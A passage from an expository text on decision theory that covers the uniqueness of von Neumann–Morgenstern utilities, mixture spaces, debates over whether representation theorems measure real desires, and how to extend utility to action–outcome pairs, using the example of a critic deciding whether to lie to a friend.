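So p ~ L(E(p)). On this scale, the expected utility of a lottery p is the probability of the best outcome in L(E(p)), which the agent finds exactly as good as p.

The lottery p is as good as L(E(p)), which gives b with probability E(p), and the same holds for q. By transitivity, p ≽ q exactly when L(E(p)) ≽ L(E(q)). Since a higher chance of b is always better, this holds exactly when E(p) ≥ E(q).

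It is easier to prove the converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive because the order of real numbers is. The expected utility of αp + (1−α)r is αE(p) + (1−α)E(r), so mixing the same proportion of r into two lotteries scales both expected utilities by α and adds the same amount to each. This cannot reverse their order, as independence requires. Continuity holds because a small enough change in α changes this sum by as little as we like.

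### Uniqueness

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lets us assign 0 and 1 to any two outcomes that the agent does not find equally good, not just the worst and the best, and measure every other outcome against them. This is convenient when a new outcome is better or worse than all the previous ones.

Suppose the office starts offering hot chocolate, which the colleague prefers to tea. We look for the gamble between hot chocolate and milk that the colleague finds as good as tea. If it gives hot chocolate with probability x, then x times the utility of hot chocolate must equal 1, so the utility of hot chocolate is 1/x. At x = 0.8 it is 1.25. For tap water, which the colleague likes less than milk, we look for the gamble between tea and tap water that the colleague finds as good as milk. If it gives tea with probability x, the utility of tap water is −x/(1−x), so at x = 0.2 it is −0.25. The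 utilities of tea, coffee and milk do not change.

Different starting points lead to different numbers, but only the zero and the unit can differ. Let u be the function from the proof, and let v be any other function whose expected values reproduce the agent's ranking. Since b ≻ w, v(b) is greater than v(w). Every outcome o is as good as the lottery that gives b with probability u(o) and w otherwise, so v must give both the same expected value:

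v(o) = u(o)v(b) + (1 − u(o))v(w) = (v(b) − v(w))u(o) + v(w).

This has the form αu(o) + β, where α = v(b) − v(w) > 0 and β = v(w). Once we have chosen numbers for b and w, the agent's preferences determine the numbers for all other outcomes.

Rescaling the utilities does not change the ranking. For example, multiplying the colleague's utilities by 100 and subtracting 20 gives tea 80, coffee 50 and milk −20. The 60% chance of coffee then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 20 = 22, and the 50% chance of tea has 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 20 = 30, so the second gamble still ranks higher. Milk's negative utility does not mean that the colleague dislikes milk.

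### Mixture spaces

The proof uses very little information about what lotteries are. In 1953, the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved such a theorem for any mixture space, which is a set whose members can be mixed according to three rules. First, a mixture that gives p the whole weight is just p. Second, the order in which we name the two components doesn't matter. Third, a mixture of p and q, mixed again with q, reduces to a single mixture of p and q, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule 3:C:b.

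Herstein and Milnor then assumed that preferences over the mixture space are complete and transitive, and satisfy a form of continuity. They needed independence only for half-and-half mixtures: if p ~ q, then an equal mixture of p and r is as good as an equal mixture of q and r. These conditions hold exactly when there is a function U on the mixture space that gives better things higher numbers and satisfies

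U(αp + (1−α)q) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(q).

For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, U is expected utility, where an outcome's utility is the value U assigns to getting it for certain. The theorem doesn't require the set of outcomes to be finite or to have a best and a worst member. It applies to lotteries over action–outcome pairs just as it does to lotteries over drinks, as long as the agent's preferences extend to all of them.

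The weights need not be probabilities. For example, suppose one gamble is a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing, and another pays £40 for certain. An equal mixture by chance pays £40 with probability 1/2, £100 with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 1/4. We could instead average the payments, matching the worse half of one gamble with the worse half of the other and the better half with the better half, which gives a coin toss that pays £20 or £70. This operation also obeys the three rules, so an agent who satisfies independence for it also has a function U, but a different one. The economist Menahem Yaari built a theory of risk on this idea in 1987, in which a gamble's value is linear in money instead of in probability. The quantity an agent appears to average therefore depends on the kind of mixing for which their preferences satisfy independence.

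### Preferences and strengths of desire

We measure an agent's utilities by assuming that the agent values gambles at their expected utility, so it may look circular to then conclude that the agent maximises expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that we are only using the principle backwards. We usually use it to work out the best choice from beliefs and desires, but here we use it to work out desires from choices. Measuring anything unobservable requires assuming some connection between it and something observable.

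This is a fair defence of the method, but it reveals an assumption. We observed that the colleague finds coffee as good as a 70% chance of tea, and from this we assume that, relative to milk, their desire for coffee is 70% as strong as their desire for tea.

Other numbers can represent the same preferences if we combine them differently. For example, if we replace each utility u(o) with 10 to the power u(o), tea gets 10, coffee about 5.01 and milk 1. We then value a gamble by raising each outcome's number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. A 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of milk is worth 5.01^0.6 × 1^0.4, or about 2.63.

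| | Tea | Coffee | Milk | 60% chance of coffee | 50% chance of tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Multiplying | 10 | 5.01 | 1 | 2.63 | 3.16 |

The second method always gives 10 to the power of the expected utility, so it ranks every pair of gambles the same way as the first. But the step from milk to coffee is more than twice the step from coffee to tea in the first row, and smaller than it in the second. This does not contradict the uniqueness proof, which covers only functions that we combine by averaging. So when we called the ratio of two steps a fact about the person, we were assuming that averaging is the right way to combine the numbers.

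The second row could describe a real person who feels that coffee is slightly closer to milk than to tea, but who still insists on a 70% chance of tea before giving up coffee because they are cautious about gambles.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a problem of this kind in 2000 about degrees of belief in theories such as Savage's, which derive both an agent's probabilities and their utilities from preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* sets out a version of his example. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with probabilities p. We can replace each probability with 9p + 1, so that a 70% chance becomes 7.3. We then value an option by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its new number, subtracting that utility once, and adding up the differences. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, the total is always nine times the expected utility, and the ranking stays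 the same. The new numbers break the laws of probability, because they run from 1 to 10 and the numbers for an event and its opposite add up to 11. So it seems that we can't tell from preferences whether an agent's beliefs obey those laws.

### From representation to reality

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that this gap undermines the use of such theorems both to explain what utilities and degrees of belief are and to show that we ought to maximise expected utility. They point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, but that does not make it one. Likewise, we can represent an agent who satisfies the axioms as maximising expected utility, but the agent's mind may work in some other way.

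In Meacham and Weisberg's main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences do not change, so he goes on protecting Irene Adler although he now wants her in danger. If we construct his utilities from his preferences, we get the ones he had before the blow. A natural objection is that nobody could be in this state, because what we want and what we prefer are too closely connected. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on an assumption that is not part of the theorem and needs to be defended.

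Representation Accuracy is the assumption that if someone's preferences have an expected utility representation, the numbers in it describe what the person really believes and desires. It plays the same role as the premise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the constructed function is the agent's true utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, so only the claim about desires applies to their theorem.

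If we treat the assumption as a factual claim, actual people offer little support for it, since many violate the axioms. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295, and it is hard to find plausible utilities that explain both choices. This evidence doesn't count against Representation Accuracy, which applies only to people who satisfy the axioms. But Meacham and Weisberg argue that no evidence supports it either, because psychologists have never studied such people. An agent could satisfy the axioms by following some rule other than expected utility, or without having numerical desires at all.

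Alternatively, we could use "utility" only for the numbers that the construction yields, which would make the assumption true by definition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition comes close to this. But everyone who has utilities in this sense automatically maximises expected utility, so nobody could fail to follow the advice to maximise it.

The axioms only connect a person's preferences with each other, which matters for the argument that rational people maximise expected utility. Suppose Jones wants nothing more than the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. He has acted against his own desires, yet he satisfies every axiom if his preferences as a whole match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility. To find fault with him, we need a principle that connects his preferences with what he wants.

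Meacham and Weisberg object to the weaker claim that rational people act as if they maximised expected utility. They think it makes the theorem pointless, because acting this way is the same as satisfying the axioms, and the argument began with the premise that we should satisfy them. This seems right about justification, but the construction is still useful for measurement. One number for coffee settles the colleague's preference between every pair of gambles, so we don't have to ask about each pair. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mainly wanted such a measure for their theory of games, and it doesn't require any view about how strongly the colleague desires coffee.

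### Replies to the gap

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson accept that the numbers need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but argue that the expected utility representation still looks like the best explanation of the agent's preferences. It would be a strange coincidence if someone's choices fit a simple formula combining desires and probabilities but nothing in their mind corresponded to its parts.

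The reply gives us reason to think that something in the agent's mind lies behind the numbers. It gives a weaker reason to choose averaging over a rival that fits the same choices equally well, such as the multiplying method. Averaging is simpler, but other evidence can outweigh simplicity. If the colleague told us, without considering any gamble, that coffee was closer to milk than to tea, the multiplying numbers would explain both the statement and the choices. For people who violate the axioms, the inference may even support abandoning expected utility, because Meacham and Weisberg hold that theories which do so predict actual choices better.

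Another possibility is that some of the rival formulas are equivalent. Averaging and multiplying may be two ways of describing the same state of mind, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of describing the same temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends this view for degrees of belief. It argues that Zynda's numbers from 1 to 10 describe the same beliefs as ordinary probabilities, and so do numbers that we multiply where we would add probabilities. The philosopher Alan Hájek had replied to Zynda that only functions that obey the standard axioms count as probabilities. The paper objects that this matters only if there is just one correct way to assign numbers to beliefs.

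On this view, formulas that produce the same preferences can still describe different agents. For example, an agent might believe everything less firmly than the probabilities warrant, with a degree of belief equal to the square of the probability, so that a 70% chance gets 0.49. If they then weigh outcomes by the square roots of these degrees of belief, they will have the same preferences as an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Their beliefs and attitude to risk are really different, even though no choice reveals the difference.

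The same distinction applies to utilities. In the multiplying row of the table, we could compare the steps by division instead of subtraction. Coffee's utility is then about five times milk's, and tea's is about twice coffee's, so the step from milk to coffee is again the larger one. If division is the right way to compare the steps, the two rows agree and the conflict was only a matter of notation. If instead the colleague can judge directly that two steps are equally large, and these judgements match subtraction in the second row, the rows describe different people. We cannot tell which is true from choices between gambles.

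Zynda himself went further, suggesting that only the features all the representations share are real. For beliefs, that leaves facts such as "she thinks rain is more likely than snow", but not how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg answer that we need the sizes of such differences too. You would hardly pause before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might pause before betting on Bush being an alien rather than Dick Cheney. The sizes of the differences in your confidence help to explain why. Applied to utilities, Zynda's suggestion would leave only the preference order of the drinks, which is what the ordinalists allowed.

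Meacham and Weisberg recommend a more modest approach. They would treat strength of desire as an everyday notion that psychologists refine through research. They would defend the principle of maximising expected utility as we defend ethical principles, by weighing its advantages and checking it against cases.

### Starting from utilities instead

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) reverses the construction by taking the agent's probabilities and utilities as given and using them to work out what the agent ought to prefer. If this works, people can break the rule "maximise expected utility", because their utilities no longer depend on what they choose.

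His theory starts from dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if it gives a better result whatever happens. He then adds rules for when an agent should be indifferent between options. Under the most important one, a trade-off rule, two options are equally good if one is better by a given amount in some circumstances, the other is better by the same amount in equally probable circumstances, and their results are equally good in all other circumstances.

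Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed 1 unit of utility and a coin toss worth 3 units on heads and 0 on tails. Dominance alone can't rank these options, because the toss is better on heads and worse on tails. But moving 1.5 units from heads to tails makes the toss worth 1.5 units either way, and the trade-off rule counts this as equally good as the original toss. It is better than a guaranteed 1 unit by dominance, so the agent should prefer the original toss. Easwaran proves that dominance and trade-offs together yield every strict preference of ordinary expected utility theory if the possible utilities have upper and lower limits and we can always divide a set of circumstances into less probable parts.

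The rules also work in some cases where expected utility gives no answer. Suppose we add a separate toss to the coin game with an infinite average payoff, and the toss adds 3 units on heads and subtracts 1 on tails. Expected utility is infinite with or without the toss, so it can't rank the two versions. But if we move 1.5 units from heads to tails, the version with the toss gives at least half a unit more whatever happens, so the agent should prefer it.

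The trade-off rule does not settle the dispute over Allais's choices. A risk-averse person thinks a unit matters more in circumstances where they are already doing badly, so they consider moving 1.5 units from heads to tails an improvement rather than a matter of indifference. Easwaran acknowledges that his rule conflicts with the theory of Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends this kind of caution. He suspects that a modified rule could accommodate her theory, but does not work one out.

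The greater problem is that the trade-off rule needs facts about when one difference in value equals another. Easwaran leaves open what in the agent's psychology makes these facts true, and allows that the answer may again depend on representation theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had turned to gambles to avoid relying on such comparisons. Easwaran also describes a compromise, which derives the utilities from preferences in the usual way and then uses his rules to extend the agent's preferences to the infinite cases. This compromise would keep his additional comparisons, but the claim that the utilities measure real desires would again need a separate defence.

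## Treating an action and its outcome as a single prize

The most direct way to extend the theorem to causes and effects is to treat each action–outcome pair (a, o) as a prize, so that the agent ranks lotteries over these pairs instead of lotteries over bare outcomes. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, points out that we can always describe a consequence more finely, and that its value often depends on where, when and to whom it happens. For example, cold beer is welcome in the evening but not first thing in the morning. Including the action that led to an outcome refines the description in the same way.

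The axioms and the proof do not depend on what a prize contains. Selden (2013), in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, traces this observation to Samuelson, who noted in 1952 that essentially the same axioms cover lotteries over money and over bundles of goods. The example at the time was a lottery ticket that entitles its holder to weekly amounts of milk and wine.

### The theorem for pairs

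Take a finite set of pairs and all the lotteries over them, and write p(a, o) for the probability that lottery p gives the pair (a, o). If the agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms, there is a function U such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σp(a, o)U(a, o) ≥ Σq(a, o)U(a, o),

where each sum runs over all the pairs. As before, only the zero and the unit of U are arbitrary.

Suppose a critic's friend has written a bad novel and asks for the critic's opinion. The critic can tell the truth or lie, and the friend ends up glad or hurt. The friend might be glad of an honest answer, or hurt by a lie they see through, so all four pairs of action and outcome are possible. The critic likes (truth, glad) best and (lie, hurt) least, so we give these pairs the utilities 1 and 0. The critic finds (lie, glad) as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of (truth, glad) and a 40% chance of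 (lie, hurt). The critic finds (truth, hurt) as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of (truth, glad) and a 60% chance of (lie, hurt).

| | Friend glad | Friend hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0.4 |
| Lie | 0.6 | 0 |

If the friend would be glad with probability 0.3 after hearing the truth and 0.8 after hearing a lie, telling the truth has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and lying has 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the critic tells the truth. With these utilities, the critic lies only when the probability of a glad friend is more than 2/3 higher, in absolute terms, after a lie than after the truth. Someone who cared only about the friend's feelings would lie whenever it raised that probability at all.

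### Separating the action from the outcome

The critic's table has a simple pattern. Telling the truth is worth 0.4 more than lying, however the friend feels, and a glad friend is worth 0.6 more than a hurt one, whatever the critic said. So we can write

U(a, o) = u(o) + c(a),

with u(glad) = 0.6, c(truth) = 0.4, and 0 for both "hurt" and "lie". This describes a person who cares about results and also puts a fixed price on lying.

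Not every U splits in this way. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn found a test that uses only preferences. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, remarks that most procedures for rating people and products assume that values add up, often without saying so, and that nobody had given a satisfactory definition of this assumption in terms of gambles. In the case of actions and outcomes, his condition concerns two coin tosses:

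- one gives (a, o) on heads and (b, o′) on tails;
- the other gives (a, o′) on heads and (b, o) on tails.

Both tosses give each action and each outcome a probability of one half, and they differ only in which action goes with which outcome. Additive independence is the condition that the agent is indifferent between the tosses for all actions a and b and all outcomes o and o′.

To see why this makes U split, choose any action a₀ and any outcome o₀ as reference points. Applying the condition to a, a₀, o and o₀ gives

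½U(a, o) + ½U(a₀, o₀) = ½U(a, o₀) + ½U(a₀, o),

and therefore

U(a, o) = U(a₀, o) + [U(a, o₀) − U(a₀, o₀)].

The first term depends only on the outcome and the bracket only on the action, so we can call them u(o) and c(a). Conversely, if U is the sum of u and c, both tosses have the same expected utility, because they contain the same actions and outcomes. The functions u and c must share a unit, but each can have its own zero.

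An additive U is much easier to measure. Ten actions and ten outcomes make 100 pairs. After fixing the zero and the unit, we have to find 98 utilities in general, but only 17 if U is additive.

A more lenient critic might think that a lie does little harm if it works. Suppose this critic's utilities match the table, except that (lie, glad) has utility 0.9. A coin toss between (truth, hurt) and (lie, glad) is then worth 0.65, while one between (truth, glad) and (lie, hurt) is worth only 0.5. Lying lowers this critic's utility by 0.1 when the friend is glad and by 0.4 when the friend is hurt, so no single number c(lie) can represent the loss.

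Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, describe a weaker condition that still gives U a manageable form. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries over outcomes in the same way whichever action we hold fixed, and ranks lotteries over actions in the same way whichever outcome we hold fixed. If we set U(a₀, o₀) = 0, then

U(a, o) = U(a, o₀) + U(a₀, o) + kU(a, o₀)U(a₀, o),

where k is a constant that measures how the action and the outcome interact. If better actions and better outcomes have higher numbers, a positive k means that each makes the other more valuable, and a negative k means that each partly replaces the other. For the lenient critic, with "lie" and "hurt" as the reference points, 1 = 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.36k, so k is about −0.83. Honesty and a glad friend partly replace each other. When k is 0, we are back to the additive case. If this weaker condition holds, we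 can establish that k is 0 from a single indifference between two of Fishburn's tosses, provided that the two actions differ in value and so do the two outcomes.

### What the agent's other preferences leave open

Many agents may have no preferences about lotteries in which chance selects their action, so we need to know how much of U we can recover without those preferences.

Suppose first that the critic only ranks pairs that are certain to occur. From best to worst, they are (truth, glad), (lie, glad), (truth, hurt) and (lie, hurt). As with tea, coffee and milk, this ranking determines only the order of the utilities.

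A ranking of sure things can also be used to compare differences in value if both components vary by small degrees. Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain how to do this for a person who adds up the values of two goods, such as wine and milk. We choose a small increase in wine and find how much extra milk is exactly as good. We then ask about the same increase in wine again, starting from the larger amount of milk, and so on. Each step in this series of milk quantities has the same value. But truth and lies rarely vary by such small degrees. Even when the method works, its numbers need not be the ones the person averages when facing a lottery. For example, multiplying the square roots of the two quantities ranks bundles in the same order as adding their logarithms. If the person averages the products, a coin toss between four units of each good and one unit of each is worth 2.5, so it beats a sure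 2.25 units of each. If the person averages the sums of logarithms, the toss is only as good as 2 units of each, so the sure bundle wins.

Preferences over lotteries within each action provide more information. For each action a, the original theorem gives a utility function u_a over outcomes, with its own zero and unit. Suppose the friend might also be unmoved, and that the critic, whether lying or telling the truth, is indifferent between an unmoved friend and a 50% chance each of a glad friend and a hurt one. A single function u, with 1 for glad, 0.5 for unmoved and 0 for hurt, then describes the critic's preferences under both actions. But it does not determine whether the critic would rather lie and please the friend or tell the truth and hurt them. U(a, o) could be γ(a)u(o) + δ(a) for any positive γ(a) and any δ(a). With two actions, this leaves four numbers free, compared with two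 under the theorem for pairs.

Let (a, p) be a lottery p over outcomes that the agent reaches by action a. Suppose the agent ranks all such prospects, including (a, p) against (b, q) for different actions a and b. This ranking covers every choice between two actions with known chances, but it does not guarantee that a single U exists.

Here is a counterexample. Let u_a and u_b both run from 0 to 1, and suppose that a lottery worth x under a is always exactly as good as one worth x² under b. The whole ranking is complete and transitive, and within each action the agent maximises expected utility, so all the within-action axioms hold. If a single U represented the ranking, its values under each action would have to be a rescaling of that action's own utilities. There would be positive numbers α and α′, and numbers β and β′, such that

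αx + β = α′x² + β′ for every x from 0 to 1.

Setting x = 0 shows that β = β′, and setting x = 1 then shows that α = α′. But at x = ½ the left side is α/2 + β and the right side is α/4 + β, and these cannot be equal when α is positive.

These preferences aren't absurd. Let a be lying and b telling the truth, and suppose the friend can only be glad or hurt. If the friend's reaction is certain, this critic doesn't mind whether lying or honesty led to it. If the reaction is uncertain, the critic prefers honesty, so lying with a 50% chance of a glad friend is only as good as telling the truth with a 25% chance. The critic might explain that a lie is excusable only when you know how the friend will react.

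### Putting two actions on one scale

To exclude such cases, we need a condition that connects mixtures under one action with mixtures under another:

*If (a, p) ~ (b, q) and (a, p′) ~ (b, q′), then for every λ between 0 and 1, (a, λp + (1−λ)p′) ~ (b, λq + (1−λ)q′).*

We can call this the matching condition. A critic who refuses to lie when the friend's reaction is uncertain violates it. This critic considers lying and telling the truth equally good if the friend is certain to be glad, and also if the friend is certain to be hurt. The condition therefore requires the critic to consider them equally good when each reaction has a probability of one half.

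We also need a form of continuity across actions. If (b, q) ranks strictly between two lotteries under a, then some mixture of those two lotteries, also under a, must be exactly as good as (b, q). With this condition, a complete and transitive ranking, and expected utility within each action, we can construct a common scale.

A value x under a matches a value y under b if lotteries with those values are equally good. By transitivity, no value has two matches, and higher values have higher matches. Suppose x₀ matches y₀ and x₁ matches y₁, where x₀ < x₁. By the matching condition, λx₁ + (1−λ)x₀ matches λy₁ + (1−λ)y₀ for every λ between 0 and 1. So the matches between x₀ and x₁ form a straight line, y = αx + β, with α > 0.

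Any other match lies on the same line. For example, suppose x₂ is above x₁ and matches y₂. Then x₁ is a mixture of x₀ and x₂, so the match for x₁ lies on the straight line from (x₀, y₀) to (x₂, y₂). Since x₁ has only one match, this is the line we already have. We can therefore define

U(a, o) = αu_a(o) + β and U(b, o) = u_b(o),

and equally good lotteries will have equal expected utilities, whichever action leads to them.

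We still have to check lotteries that have no match. Each action has a best lottery. The worse of these two is either already part of a match or lies between an existing match and the better one, in which case it has a match by continuity across actions. So any lotteries above the highest match all belong to the same action, and they rank above every lottery under the other. By the same argument, applied to the worst lotteries, any lotteries below the lowest match all belong to one action and rank below every lottery under the other. The new scale ranks all these unmatched lotteries correctly.

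Two answers are enough to recover the first critic's table without lotteries that select the critic's action. Suppose the critic finds telling the truth to a friend who will certainly be hurt as good as lying with a two-thirds chance of a glad friend, and lying to a friend who will certainly be glad as good as telling the truth with a one-third chance of a glad friend. On the scale for lying, with 0 for hurt and 1 for glad, (truth, hurt) is worth 2/3. Telling the truth with a one-third chance of a glad friend is worth 1, so raising that chance from 0 to one third adds 1/3. Raising it to certainty adds three times as much, so (truth, glad) is worth 5/3. Dividing everything by 5/3 gives the same values as before: 0.4 for (truth, hurt), 0.6 for (lie, glad) and 1 for (truth, glad).

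We can also use the matching condition to check these numbers. Halfway between the two answers, telling the truth with a one-sixth chance that the friend is glad should be as good as lying with a five-sixths chance. If the critic disagrees, there is no common U.

However, a failed check may reflect the way we measured each action's utilities. Abdellaoui and Gonzales report that the utility functions people reveal depend systematically on the probabilities in the questions, and are more curved when the better result has a high probability. We should therefore use the same probabilities for both actions to avoid creating a mismatch.

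### When the ranges do not overlap

The construction requires the two actions to share a whole interval of values. If they share only one point, for instance because the worst result of telling the truth is exactly as good as the best result of lying, the scales must agree at that point, but we can choose the unit of each scale separately.

If the two actions' utilities don't overlap at all, they are even less constrained. Suppose a critic ranks every honest answer above every lie. We could assign 2 to (truth, glad), 1 to (truth, hurt), 0.5 to (lie, glad) and 0 to (lie, hurt). We could also subtract 100 from the two utilities for lying. Both assignments rank lotteries the same way as long as each lottery involves only one action. But the assignments give different answers about whether a 90% chance of (truth, glad) and a 10% chance of (lie, hurt) is better than (truth, hurt) for certain,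 which has utility 1 in both. The gamble's expected utility is 1.8 under the first assignment and −8.2 under the second. Only the critic's preferences about lotteries that mix the two actions could show which assignment is right.

A third action can sometimes let us compare the scales for two others. If the results of saying nothing range from worse than the best result of lying to better than the worst result of telling the truth, we can convert the scale for lying into the scale for silence, and that into the scale for telling the truth. Selden uses a similar chain for pairs of goods, because some combinations of milk and wine may be better than any amount of milk combined with a given quantity of wine. He credits the idea to his earlier work with Rossman (1978), on people who choose a known amount of consumption now and a lottery over consumption later. Their problem has the same structure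 as ours, because each prospect fixes the amount consumed now, just as each of our prospects fixes an action. They could not apply the standard axioms either, because a mixture of two such prospects is generally not a prospect of the same kind.

### Why accept the matching condition?

If the agent ranks lotteries that mix actions, the matching condition follows from independence. In a coin toss between (a, p) and (a, p′), independence lets us replace (a, p) with the equally good (b, q), and then (a, p′) with the equally good (b, q′), without making the toss better or worse. This gives a toss between (b, q) and (b, q′), as the condition requires for λ = ½, and the same argument works for other values of λ. But after the first replacement, the toss is between (b, q) and (a, p′), so chance selects the action. An agent with no preferences about such tosses cannot use this argument and has to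 decide separately whether to accept the matching condition.

Savage's sure-thing reasoning offers some support. Suppose the friend will be glad if it is sunny and hurt if it rains, whatever the critic says, and sun and rain are equally likely. The critic who won't gamble with a lie doesn't mind which answer to give after seeing either sun or rain, but strictly prefers to be honest before looking outside. That seems odd, since neither discovery would give the critic a reason to prefer honesty.

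The critic can answer that lying without knowing the result is reckless, and that recklessness is bad in itself. If so, "lie" is too coarse a description of the action, and we need separate entries for lying with and without knowledge of the result. This answer is plausible here, although critics of the approach object that with enough entries we could fit any behaviour.

Even an agent who satisfies the matching condition may depart from expected utility when lotteries mix actions. An example of Selden's shows how this can happen. A person evaluates a lottery over two goods by averaging the square root of the quantity of each good separately, and then multiplying the two averages. If the quantity of one good is fixed, this is ordinary expected utility, with the product of the two square roots as the utility of a bundle. So all prospects with a fixed first good have a common scale. Now let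 both goods vary:

- the first lottery is a coin toss between 1 unit of each good, and 4 units of the first with 1/4 of the second;
- the second is a coin toss between 1 unit of the first good with 64/25 of the second, and 9/4 of the first with 1/25 of the second.

Both options are worth 9/8, so the person is indifferent between them. If we mix each half and half with a sure 1/4 unit of each good, the mixtures are worth 0.625 and 0.6125, so the person prefers the first, which violates independence.

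Selden restores independence with a condition he calls Coherence. If every bundle in a lottery is replaced with an equally good bundle containing the same chosen quantity of the first good, Coherence requires the new lottery to be exactly as good as the old one. Coherence, independence when the first good is fixed, and some background assumptions about continuity and about more being better are together necessary and sufficient for expected utility over all the lotteries. Someone can satisfy Coherence and still violate independence. If they make Allais's choices at one fixed quantity of a good, Coherence implies that they make corresponding choices at other quantities, and in some lotteries where both goods vary. Selden recommends testing Coherence and independence separately, and in 2013 he knew of no experiments comparable to Allais's that used bundles as prizes.

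Someone deciding whether to lie may not need to rank lotteries over both actions and outcomes. They have to compare one action with another, and a common scale for fixed actions is enough for that. Lotteries over both become relevant if one of the options is to decide by tossing a coin.

### Letting a coin choose

The most natural way to offer the critic a toss between (truth, glad) and (lie, hurt) is to let a coin determine what the critic says. In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) objects to a similar device in Duncan Luce and David Krantz's 1971 theory, where agents rank decisions with several parts, each conditional on a different event. Armendt grants that isolated examples may make sense, but finds such decisions "in general highly unintuitive".

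Players in game theory choose their moves at random, and anyone can agree to act on a coin toss. The main difficulty is that randomising an action may change it. Someone who lies because a coin came up tails has not decided to deceive this particular friend, which might make the lie less bad. It might also make the lie worse, because the liar treated the friend's feelings as a game. In either case, the prize in the lottery is "lie because of a coin", and the utility of that prize may differ from that of an ordinary lie.

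Suppose the first critic's utilities are those in the table, but the critic values any lottery that leaves the choice of action to chance at 0.1 less than its expected utility. To measure the utility of (lie, glad), we look for an equally good gamble between (truth, glad) and (lie, hurt). The critic now asks for a 70% chance of the better pair instead of 60%, to make up for the penalty. For (truth, hurt), the critic asks for 50% instead of 40%. If we ignored the penalty, we would record utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both 0.1 too high.

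These errors make the recorded utilities contradict the critic's choices. With the recorded numbers, a toss between (truth, hurt) and (lie, glad) is worth 0.6, and one between (truth, glad) and (lie, hurt) is worth 0.5. But the critic is indifferent between the two tosses, because both have a true expected utility of 0.5 and both incur the penalty. The questions with a fixed action still give the correct 0.4 and 0.6, so we can detect an aversion to randomising by measuring the utilities both ways and comparing the results.

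The penalty also violates continuity. For this critic, telling the truth with a 90% chance of a glad friend is worth 0.94, and (truth, glad) for certain is worth more. But a gamble that almost always gives (truth, glad), with a one-in-a-million chance of (lie, hurt), is worth just under 0.9. However small we make that chance, the gamble never becomes better than telling the truth with a 90% chance of a glad friend. Continuity plays a similar role in Selden's results. If someone's preferences are continuous and follow expected utility whenever both goods vary, they must also follow it when one good is fixed. Without continuity, preferences can follow different rules for the two kinds of lottery.

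### Pairs that cannot occur

If we combine every action with every outcome, some pairs may be impossible. Abdellaoui and Gonzales accept this for ordinary goods. Their method for comparing cars includes a 1.1-litre Opel at 11,600 euros, whether or not anyone makes one, because people can have preferences about things they can only imagine. This is a reasonable reply for cars, but it does not help with pairs that contradict themselves, such as "refuse the bet and win it".

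The theorem for pairs works with any finite set of prizes, so we can leave out impossible pairs, provided that the agent ranks every lottery over the rest. But leaving them out makes it harder to separate the value of the action from the value of the outcome, because Fishburn's tosses require all four combinations of two actions and two outcomes. Fishburn (1970) devotes part of a chapter of *Utility Theory for Decision Making* to sets with missing combinations. When such a set is finite, U still splits into u(o) + c(a) if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each action has the same total probability in both and so does each outcome.

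However, the parts may no longer be unique. In an extreme case, the truth always hurts the friend and a lie always pleases them, so only (truth, hurt) and (lie, glad) remain. If the critic prefers (lie, glad), the reason could be kindness, a taste for lying, or both. When each action leads to a single outcome that no other action shares, preferences over pairs cannot reveal how much of a pair's value comes from the action.

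### Lotteries that cannot occur

A lottery can be impossible even though each of its prizes is possible, and this is more damaging because the theorem requires preferences over all lotteries. The philosopher John Broome is known for raising this problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates it with an example of Machina's. A mother can give a treat to her daughter Abbie, give it to her son Ben, or toss a coin. She would rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she prefers the toss to both because it is fair. No utilities for "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" can represent these preferences, because the expected utility of the toss would have to lie between the two.

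Pairing each action with its outcome solves that problem by distinguishing a treat the mother gives directly from one the coin awards. If she cares about this difference, part of what matters to her about a direct gift is that chance did not decide who got it. To measure the utilities of the two direct gifts, we would have to offer her a lottery between them. That lottery is contradictory because its results would have to come about without chance, so we can hardly expect her to have a preference about it.

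If we keep such lotteries, completeness requires preferences about impossible things, but if we exclude them, independence and continuity refer to mixtures that don't exist. The book regards this as a drawback of letting agents care about anything they like. Agents may still have utilities for action-outcome pairs, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can no longer construct them all. Savage's theory has a similar difficulty because it requires acts that lead to the same outcome in all circumstances, whether or not such acts are possible.

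Holding the action fixed avoids part of the problem. We can vary the bias of the coin and ask the mother which toss, if any, is as good as giving the treat directly to Ben. If one is, we can put the direct gift on the same utility scale as the tosses without mixing it with another direct gift. But if she prefers every toss to every direct gift, no toss matches, and the utility difference between tosses and direct gifts stays undetermined.

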